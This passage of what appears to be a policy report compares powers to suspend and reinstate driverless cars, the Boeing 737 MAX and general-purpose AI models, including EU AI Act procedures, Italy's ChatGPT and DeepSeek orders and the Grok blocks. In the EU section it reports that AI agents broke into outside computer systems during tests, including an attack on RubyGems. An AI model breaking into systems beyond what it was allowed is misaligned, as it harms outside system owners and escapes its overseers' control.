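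Tesla argued that "capability" described what its cars could do after future software updates. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), Judge Juliet Cox would not dismiss the case before the DMV could present its evidence. At the hearing, Tesla's lawyer said the company had consistently told drivers to supervise the software.

Tesla also used the DMV's slowness as a defense. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), the company argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016 and had let it use them for years. A regulator that waits too long for perfect evidence may therefore weaken its own case.

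Cox found the advertising misleading and proposed suspending both licenses for 30 days. The DMV accepted her findings but reduced the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before a suspension of its dealer license would begin. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) gives the period as 90 days and quotes the DMV's director as wanting to give Tesla "one more chance."

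Neither suspension took effect because Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)." The company still disputes the finding, and Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* that it had asked a Los Angeles court to overturn the order. Tesla objects to being portrayed as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

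The threat of suspension got Tesla to change its marketing without losing a day of sales. But the change took more than three years, during which buyers could have trusted the software more than they should have. Such a delay would be indefensible if the DMV thought the cars were about to injure someone.

Most of the delay came before the outside judge's hearing began. The DMV reached its decision 1,237 days after July 28, 2022, and 1,089 of those days passed before the hearing opened. The hearing lasted five days, Cox issued her proposed decision about four months later, and the DMV took another 26 days to review it. A strict deadline for starting the hearing would have saved far more time than removing the judge.

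### The trade between speed and error

A quick review like the NTSB's shortens mistaken suspensions, but it can also put dangerous vehicles back on the road. Suppose the DMV issues ten immediate suspensions, three of them mistaken, and reaches a correct final decision on each after 56 days. The three wrongly suspended companies lose a total of 168 days of operation.

Now suppose a reviewer looks at each order after seven days and lifts two of the three mistaken ones. The needless loss falls from 168 days to 70, a saving of 98 days. But the reviewer also wrongly lifts one of the seven justified orders, and a dangerous fleet runs for the remaining 49 days. With these invented figures, the review is worthwhile only if a dangerous day does less than twice as much harm as a needlessly lost one. If the fault could kill road workers, a dangerous day probably does more harm than that.

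An early reviewer should therefore lift an order only when the DMV has clearly failed to show an emergency. Speeding up the final decision would be safer. Reaching it in 28 days would cut the loss from the mistaken orders from 168 days to 84, without returning any dangerous cars to the road early. The parties would have less time to prepare, and the decision might be less accurate, but the company already holds most of the data and has a strong reason to produce it.

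### Why the reviewer should come from outside

A DMV employee who reviews an immediate order must decide whether colleagues, and perhaps the director, were wrong to shut down a company's business. Admitting a mistake would embarrass the department. Upholding a doubtful order is safer for the employee, because the public will blame the DMV if it lets the cars return and someone dies.

The federal Constitution generally allows the same agency to investigate a case and judge it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a medical board could do both in a doctor's case, unless there was some further reason to think it biased. But in *California DUI Lawyers Association v. Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), a California appeal court ruled that the DMV had violated due process in drunk-driving license cases by having the same employee argue its side and decide the result. In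 a driverless-car hearing, the DMV should at least give those jobs to different people.

The DMV could go further by using a procedure it already has for motor carriers, such as trucking companies. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 222.02* (2016), an administrative law judge must prepare a proposed decision within ten days of receiving the completed case. The DMV then has ten days to act on the proposed decision, which becomes final if the DMV does nothing.

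For driverless cars, this would probably be faster than the current procedure. If the judge needed nothing more after the hearing, a final decision would come at most 46 days after an immediate order (5 + 21 + 10 + 10), compared with 56 days under the DMV's 30-day limit.

An outside judge might know less about automated driving than the DMV's engineers, but would only have to decide whether the evidence supports the order, and both sides could call experts. A court would be even more independent, and Anthropic's draft bill on AI models provides for court review. But courts are often too slow to be the first place a suspended company turns.

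Under the motor-carrier procedure, the DMV would still make the final decision, as it did when it reduced Tesla's penalty. But to keep a fleet off the road after a judge had found no imminent hazard, it would have to reject the judge's written decision and defend that choice in court.

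## Deciding when a system may return

A company that loses its hearing, or never asks for one, can still get its permission back by persuading the California DMV that it has fixed the fault, but the rules specify very little about what the company must show.

### What California asks for

Under the California DMV's deployment rules, a company describes how it has addressed the deficiencies that led to the order against its permit. Once the DMV is satisfied, it "shall lift" the restriction, suspension or revocation. The DMV can choose whether to act against a permit, but it cannot keep a fleet off the road as punishment after the company has fixed the deficiencies.

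Even after a revocation, the company does not have to file a new application or repeat its test miles.

The rules set no test for the repaired system and no deadline for the DMV's answer. The DMV does not have to publish the company's evidence or its own reasons for accepting it. The rules for new applications are much more specific. The DMV has 30 business days to say whether an application is complete, and it must give the public 30 days' notice before approving driverless deployment. A company must drive at least 25,000 test miles before it can add freeways to its permit, but the rules set no minimum for regaining freeway access after a ban.

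Some flexibility makes sense, because a rounding error and a failure to notice road workers require different proof that they have been fixed. The DMV could still set a suitable test in each order. California already does something similar for tower cranes. Under *Revocation or Suspension of Permit* in the California Code of Regulations, the notice suspending a crane permit must list the specific conditions for resuming work.

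The California DMV's October 2023 suspension order required Cruise to have "demonstrated" that it had corrected the deficiencies, but did not list what evidence would count. The enclosed "Request for Reinstatement" form contains one sentence making the request and spaces for a representative's name, signature and the date, but no space for a description of the repair. The DMV could have asked, for example, for simulations of a pedestrian trapped under the car and a written procedure for reporting the next crash.

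The older California Code of Regulations text required the DMV to verify that the company "has taken appropriate action". The 2026 rules are looser, requiring it to verify that the company "has described how" it addressed the problem. The order still stands until the DMV is satisfied, and the department told KQED that Waymo must demonstrate effective corrective action, so a company could argue only weakly that it may resume as soon as it has sent a good description. Restoring the old wording would rule out that argument.

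The rules also provide no hearing for a company whose request the DMV refuses or ignores. The hearing after a suspension deals with the original grounds for the suspension, and the deadline for requesting it will usually have passed. The company would probably have to ask a court to make the DMV decide.

### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX went through a much more demanding process. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

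Both crashes involved flight-control software called MCAS. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position made the control column feel too light when the nose was unusually high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to FAA (2020), it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor falsely read high, MCAS pushed the nose down, then did so again five seconds after the pilots corrected the movement with the trim switch.

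After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure and told Boeing to work on the software, but it let the planes keep flying. The second crash came four months later. The FAA then required a design in which safe flight would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

Boeing's new software compares the readings from two sensors and blocks MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It allows MCAS one push for each high reading and limits that push so that pilots can still control the plane with the column alone.

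The review also found problems that had played no part in the crashes. One was a very unlikely computer failure that would have required quick action by the pilots, so Boeing made the two flight computers check each other. Another was wiring that did not meet the FAA's separation rules.

FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) gives the dates of the main steps:

| Step | Completed | Who did the checking |
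|---|---|---|
| Pilot workload tests | December 2019 | Crews from four airlines, with FAA specialists |
| Certification flights | Around July 1, 2020 | FAA and Boeing |
| Tests of software failures | August 13, 2020 | FAA and Boeing |
| Audit of how Boeing developed the software | September 14, 2020 | FAA |
| Comments on the design changes | September 21, 2020 | The public |
| Trial of the new pilot training | September 22, 2020 | US, Brazilian, Canadian and European regulators, with airline pilots |
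| Outside review of the fixes | November 17, 2020 | Experts with no part in the original approval |
| Approval of the final design | November 17, 2020 | FAA |
| End of the grounding | November 18, 2020 | FAA |

The outside reviewers came from NASA, the Air Force, a federal transportation research center and the FAA itself, so they were only partly independent of the regulator.

Airlines could not resume passenger flights on the Boeing 737 MAX immediately after the FAA lifted its grounding order. According to AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020), the FAA still had to approve each US airline's revised training program. Pilots needed simulator training, airlines had to install the changes and test the sensors on every stored aircraft, and FAA staff would inspect each newly built aircraft in person. Boeing planned to monitor all MAX flights around the clock, according to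 Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* (2020).

Other countries' regulators examined the same Boeing data and made their own decisions. Some disagreed with the FAA about the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and wanted pilots to be able to silence a false warning by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA tried this in 42 simulator runs and found that pilots could not reach the breaker with their belts properly fastened. Pulling the wrong breaker could also create a hazard that the crew might not notice. The FAA rejected the idea, but Canada and Europe allowed it when they cleared the aircraft in January 2021. Both sides had a reasonable case, which suggests that even a long review can leave room for judgment.

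### What critics said

Flying magazine reported that families of the people killed and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticized the review and the FAA's alleged closeness to Boeing. In December 2020, investigators for the US Senate Commerce Committee said Boeing officials had improperly coached FAA test pilots during a 2019 simulator test meant to find out how quickly pilots would react without help.

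The passenger group FlyersRights sued for the technical documents behind the decision. In 2023 a federal appeals court let the FAA withhold them as confidential business information. The FAA had published a summary of about 100 pages and invited comments on the design and the training, so outsiders could follow its reasoning but could not check the data.

### Choosing what counts as proof

A regulator can ask the company to prove what caused the fault, or to show that the system now performs well. Investigators of the 737 MAX crashes used flight recordings and the known design of MCAS to identify a clear mechanism, and Boeing could change each part of it.

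Driving software is often harder to explain. The filing for Waymo's work-zone recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), leaves the space for the cause blank. Elsewhere it says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. These two faults need different repairs. If a company can't say which fault affected which incident, the regulator should demand more evidence of performance, in a wider range of conditions. Good performance is not enough without some idea of the cause, because nobody would know which conditions to test.

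The regulator must also decide how much testing to do itself. FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the MAX, but only about 50 of those on their own flight and simulator tests, while Boeing supplied more than 4,000 hours of testing. The FAA was mostly checking Boeing's evidence, and Boeing selected the scenarios for the pilot workload tests, subject to FAA approval.

A small regulator like California's DMV could hardly do more testing than the FAA did. It could still choose some of the scenarios and keep them secret until test day. An outside engineer could also ride in the cars and record the results. These steps would cost little and make coaching much harder.

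A driverless-car company has a fair claim to keep its code and sensor designs private, but a much weaker one to withhold the test it had to pass, the number of attempts and errors, and the software version. Road workers have an obvious interest in this information, and a competitor would learn very little from it.

### A staged return with numbers

Suppose the DMV lets a company back onto freeways with a trained driver at the wheel. The DMV wants 95% confidence that the cars mishandle fewer than one work zone in 1,000. As with road deaths, *n* passes without an error put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3/*n*, so the company needs about 3,000 clean passes in a row. With 50 cars making six passes a night, that would take ten nights. A pass should count as an error if the driver takes over in the work zone, because an alert driver could otherwise keep a dangerous car's record clean.

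Even a good car that makes only one error in 10,000 passes has a 26% chance of failing this test by making at least one error in 3,000. The DMV could therefore allow a single error if the company extends the test to about 4,750 passes and the car makes no others. This extension raises the chance that a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 will pass the test from 5% to about 7.6%. That increase may be acceptable, but the DMV should decide whether to allow the extension before the test begins. If it keeps granting extensions after each error, almost any system will eventually pass.

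Now suppose the company changes the software that recognizes traffic cones after 1,500 clean passes. Another 1,500 would bring the total to 3,000, but only half would involve the current software. Those 1,500 give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 500, but only 78% confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000. To reach 95% confidence in the lower rate, the company has to restart the count and complete 3,000 clean passes with the new software, making 4,500 in all.

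An update to the passenger app should not restart the count. For less clear-cut changes, the company could test the new software on recordings of the first 1,500 passes. This would catch some new mistakes, though a recording cannot show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had moved differently.

Restarting the count gives the company a reason to put off improvements, so it should finish its planned changes before the test. It should still make urgent safety repairs at once and accept the delay. The MAX review shows why retesting can be worth the delay. In 2019 an FAA board tested an early version of the new software and concluded that pilots needed ground training but no flight training. The software then changed several times. When the FAA and three other authorities evaluated the final version, they required simulator training as well.

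The calculation also assumes that the passes are independent. If the cars drive through 30 work zones 100 times each, and tend to make the same decision each time they return to a zone, the evidence is closer to 30 tests than 3,000. The DMV should require tests with different layouts, night work, rain, missing cones and workers directing traffic by hand.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would not be good enough for a large driverless fleet, because a fleet that passes 1,000 work zones a day would make one error a day. The second stage might therefore allow a tenth of the fleet to run without drivers, making 100 passes a day. Ninety days without an error would add 9,000 passes, bringing the total to 12,000, which would support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 4,000. Even then, the full fleet could be making an error every four days.

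Few companies would go 100 days without changing their software, so counting passes is not enough on its own. The company would also need protections that work when the car misjudges a work zone, such as routes that avoid planned closures and lower speeds near any sign of construction. If a driverless car enters a closed lane even once, the fleet should go back to supervised driving.

### How returns go wrong

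A company might fix only the problem behind its most recent incident. In April 2026 Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway work zones in Phoenix six times. According to its recall filing, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered active construction by driving between the cones instead. Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* dates the return to late July, so the company probably resumed in stages.

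The June update also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. If there was no construction where a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers on November 6, that improvement would not have helped. Three cars had entered a closure the day before, which suggests that the main repair was incomplete too.

The FAA avoided some of this by looking beyond MCAS to the rest of the stabilizer controls. But a review of flight-control software had little chance of finding a manufacturing fault like the missing bolts that caused a panel to blow off a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024.

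A suspension can also last so long that the company gives up, as Cruise's owner did. Boeing survived a 20-month grounding partly because it had other aircraft to sell, but a company whose only business is robotaxis might not last that long. The DMV could reduce this danger by listing the conditions for return in the suspension order and answering each request to return within, say, 30 days. If the DMV misses the deadline, the suspension should stay in place, because otherwise a slow official could put dangerous cars back on the road, but the DMV should have to say in writing what evidence is still missing.

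The opposite danger is that the regulator gives in to pressure to reopen. Boeing repeatedly predicted an early return for the MAX, and in December 2019 the FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, told the company that its schedule was unrealistic. Dickson later flew the plane himself for two hours and said he was "100% comfortable" with his family flying on it, FlightGlobal reported. His flight may have reassured passengers, but it provided almost no evidence about a failure that begins with a rare sensor fault. Officials will find it easier to resist pressure if they can point to a test that they published in advance and the company has not yet passed.

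## Powers that already exist to withdraw an AI model

In most countries, a company can release a general-purpose AI model without a permit, so a regulator that wants to take one off the market has to find the power in some other law. The European Union's AI Act provides that power. Italy has used privacy law, and Indonesia and Malaysia have blocked websites. In June 2026, the United States used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models (Euronews, 2026). China comes closest to requiring a permit.

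### The EU's sequence of powers

The AI Act applies stricter rules to models with "systemic risk," meaning the most advanced ones, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A provider developing such a model must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, but doesn't have to wait for approval.

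The provider must also assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties resemble permit conditions, except that they apply automatically and nobody checks compliance before launch. The Commission's AI Office enforces them and can escalate in four steps.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The panel's rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), require a majority of its members, or 31 votes, to issue an alert. The Commission can ignore an alert, and it can also act without one.

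The Commission can request the provider's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedures, allows the Commission to demand as much access as the company's own employees have, which can include the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The Commission can also make the company turn off any logging that would record the tests, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.

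Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the finished products that contain models. Withdrawing a system stops further supply, while recalling it also takes existing copies out of use. A provider can do both with a hosted model but can only withdraw an open-weight one.

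Read literally, the conditions for these measures make a withdrawal easier to justify than a request to reduce a systemic risk, even though withdrawal is harsher. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern," but to request a withdrawal it needs only to find the measure "necessary and appropriate." An EU court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, because EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately.

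The AI Office may hold talks with the provider before it requests any measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. This improves on the agreement that halved Cruise's fleet in August 2023, because the promise becomes part of a formal decision.

### What happens if a provider refuses

The Commission enforces its requests with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's owner, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

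Even a fine of that size may not make a company withdraw its model. Suppose a company earns 20% of its worldwide revenue in the EU, all of it from one model. A fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would equal 15% of its annual EU revenue, or about 55 days of EU sales. If the company ignored a withdrawal request for six months, it could take in more than three times the fine. It would also risk further penalties and losing cautious customers, so few companies would openly ignore a request. But they might delay, while a driverless taxi company in California could not legally keep operating during such a delay.

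The July 2026 regulation lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning the evidence looks sufficient before the provider has answered it.

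This power resembles California's power to act on an imminent hazard, but the Commission needs an apparent infringement as well as a danger. A model could be dangerous even if its provider had followed every rule, for example because someone had found a new way around its safeguards. The provider's duty to keep reducing systemic risks would probably cover many such cases, but the Commission would have to explain what the provider had failed to do.

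The interim power may also be open to challenge, though no court has ruled on this. The AI Act itself contains no such power over general-purpose models. It authorized the Commission to write procedures for evaluations and fines, and a provider could argue that an order to keep a model off the market is much more than a procedure.

Providers have some procedural protection because a recital in the Act gives them the rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation (Springlex, 2024). They normally get at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In an emergency the regulator can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Commission would be reviewing its own order, as the DMV does in California, but the company could also challenge the order in the EU's General Court.

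Neither the Act nor the July regulation sets out how a withdrawn model can be returned to the market. The Commission could list the conditions for this in its decision, but nothing expressly requires it to.

### What has applied since August 2026

Providers of new general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

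The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments passed in 2026, delayed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but did not change Articles 91 to 93. The high-risk rules now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

They also gave the AI Office more to supervise. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office now enforces the transparency rules and prohibitions for an AI system when the same company provides both the system and the model behind it. OpenAI's ChatGPT is one such system. National authorities supervise most other systems.

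The AI Office may lack the staff to do all this. Christoph described the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. An office that has to examine dozens of models with few qualified testers will probably spend longer on information requests than the law requires.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

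By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the Commission's first formal requests for information to August 24. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

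By then, several companies had disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into outside computer systems during tests. In May, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software. OpenAI did not send the Commission the incident report the Act requires, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

Asked about such incidents on September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases." *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

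In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their security. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarized an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

Three months of questions is slow compared with the six days between Waymo's Burlingame incident and the freeway ban, but the Commission has a reasonable excuse. The DMV knew which cars had entered the closure and could keep them off freeways. Many of the AI incidents happened in tests inside the companies, so withdrawing a released model from customers might not have prevented the next incident.

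It is also unclear how far the withdrawal power applies to those tests. The Commission told Soares that the duty to reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market. An order to withdraw a product makes little sense for a model that nobody outside the company can use. The Commission could more plausibly request safeguards for the tests, such as cutting off internet access, which Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested.

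Pandit also warned that a provider could shut down one model and carry on with another. If both came from similar training, the second might have the same fault. A useful order would therefore have to cover later versions until the provider had shown that they differed in the relevant way.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy took ChatGPT offline three years before the Commission had any power to do so. On March 20, 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Press reports about the bug led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an inquiry, according to its *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

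On March 30, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. It named four faults:

- OpenAI did not properly tell people what data it collected about them.
- It appeared to have no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models.
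- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

The order did not ban ChatGPT by name, but a chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day. The Garante gave OpenAI 20 days to respond.

On April 11, the Garante published the conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to do most of the following by April 30:

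- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, and show it to people before they signed up
- rely on consent or "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training, and stop relying on its contract with users
- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data
- let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible
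- ask users to confirm their age

Some conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had until May 15 to start a publicity campaign about its use of data, and until September 30 to introduce a stronger age check.

ChatGPT returned in Italy on April 28, four weeks after it went offline. By then, OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and given Europeans a form to keep their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

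California's DMV could learn from the procedure used by Italy's Garante. The Garante told OpenAI within two weeks what it had to do, published the list, and let the service return before the slower improvements were finished. OpenAI could work from that list and finished quickly, whereas Cruise had to guess what evidence would satisfy the DMV.

However, the conditions mostly concerned notices, forms and legal explanations, which a company can change in days. OpenAI did not have to retrain the model or pass a test showing that it made fewer false statements about people. A regulator worried that a model could help someone build a weapon would need evidence about the model's behavior, which could take much longer to produce.

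### The fine that followed

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a public awareness campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the decision on March 21, 2025, and annulled it on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The court annulled the Garante's whole decision on jurisdiction alone, PPC Land reported, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such office in March 2023, but by February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision, it had made its Irish company responsible for European users' data.

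The temporary order led OpenAI to make changes within four weeks, in April 2023. The fine took 19 months to impose and was later annulled, but the annulment did not reverse those changes.

The Garante would find it harder to repeat the order today, because the Irish authority would normally lead for a company based in Ireland. Another country's authority can still act alone in exceptional circumstances under Article 66 of the GDPR, but only within its own territory and for up to three months. That would have been more than enough time in 2023, because OpenAI cooperated, but a company that refused to cooperate might wait for the order to expire.

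### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy used the same power against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had gained millions of downloads within days. In late January 2025, the Garante asked the two companies behind it what data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

On January 30, the Garante ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data, in what it described as its first major decision of that year (Garante, 2026). The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

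| | ChatGPT, 2023 | DeepSeek, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Training data, false information and children's access | What data the companies collected and where they kept it |
| Company's response | Blocked Italian users and negotiated | Denied that EU law applied |
| Published list of conditions | Within two weeks | None comparable |
| Return | After four weeks | No comparable agreement within weeks |

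The order covered the companies' processing of Italian users' data, so it did not apply to every copy of the model. DeepSeek had published the weights of its main models, and anyone could still download them or use them through another company's website. This was reasonable for privacy, because someone who runs the model on a personal computer sends no data to China. But the same order would have done little about a model that gave dangerous instructions, because people could have kept using the other copies.

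### The blocks on Grok

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did the same a day later. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent notices to X and to Grok's developer, xAI, and found that the companies relied too much on users to report abuse.

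Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok using their general powers over online content, which do not depend on any law about AI models. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after X added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on February 1, after X sent a letter describing its new measures. The Indonesian government warned that it would block Grok again if the abuse continued.

The blocks lasted 12 and 22 days and probably added to the pressure on X, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the complaints X faced in many other countries. X had begun limiting image generation on January 9, before either block, and announced stronger limits within a week.

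The governments blocked the whole chatbot, although the complaint was about images. A narrower order would have disabled only the editing of photographs of real people, but only X and xAI could have carried it out. An internet provider can usually block a website or an app, but it can't see or remove one feature inside an encrypted service. People can also get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

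The EU acted more slowly. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, but Grok remained available. The AI Omnibus later banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from December 2, 2026. Regulators will therefore have a much clearer rule to enforce if they find another such tool.

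### China's registration system

China requires many AI services to get approval before launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must complete a safety assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if their service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this includes general chatbots.

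The provider applies to the Cyberspace Administration of China's provincial office, which passes the file to the national office. The provider must describe its training data and test the model's answers. The national standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. A company that builds an app on a model already on file can usually complete a simpler local registration instead. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the full filing.

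China calls this a filing, but it works much like an operating permit because a provider can't lawfully launch such a service until the CAC accepts it. The requirement covers only the public service, so a company can develop a model or use it internally without filing.

The CAC can also withdraw the permission. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. Related rules on algorithms let them revoke a filing that a company obtained with false information. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to block access. The CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse.

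The rules include little detail on how a suspended service can resume. The provider would have to correct the violation and, if it had lost its filing, probably apply again. There is no independent reviewer like the NTSB in American aviation.

China's system shows that a government can register general-purpose models and still have hundreds of them on the market. It is weaker evidence that registration prevents accidents, because many of the test questions concern political content and services must uphold "core socialist values." A model can pass by refusing to discuss politics and still be good at writing malicious software.

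### The American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

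The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let any official suspend a model. California's emergency office could learn within a day that a model was about to cause a death and still have no authority under this law to make the developer turn it off. The DMV, by contrast, can take a driverless taxi off the road the same day.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It imposes similar disclosure duties but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

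The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, a test much like the one for California's driverless cars. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's AI law. Even the original text would have left enforcement to the attorney general and the courts.

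Illinois has a frontier-model law too, and it is probably no different in this respect.

A state attorney general might still persuade a judge to stop a company under consumer-protection law, for example because it had lied about a model's safety. The attorney general would need evidence of a violation, and users would remain exposed to the model until the judge issued an order. The state laws are more useful as a source of information. An incident report to California could give the European Commission, or a future American regulator with stronger powers, a reason to investigate.

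### The existing powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Measure | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, backed by fines | None set out |
| EU AI Act, urgent | Risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | European Commission | Interim order keeping a model off the market | Prompt review by the Commission, or the EU courts |
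| EU privacy law | Unlawful use of personal data | National data protection authority | Limit or ban on processing the data | Meet the authority's conditions, as OpenAI did |
| Indonesian and Malaysian content rules | Illegal or harmful content | Communications ministry or regulator | Block on access within the country | Satisfy the government that safeguards are in place |
| Chinese generative AI rules | Serious violation, or refusal to correct one | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Suspension of the service | Correct the violation, and probably file again if the filing is lost |
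| California and New York frontier-model laws | Failure to publish or report as required | Attorney general, through the courts | Fine | None needed, because the model stays available |

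## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take two AI models offline because it had no law designed for suspending a model. Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after launching them. Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

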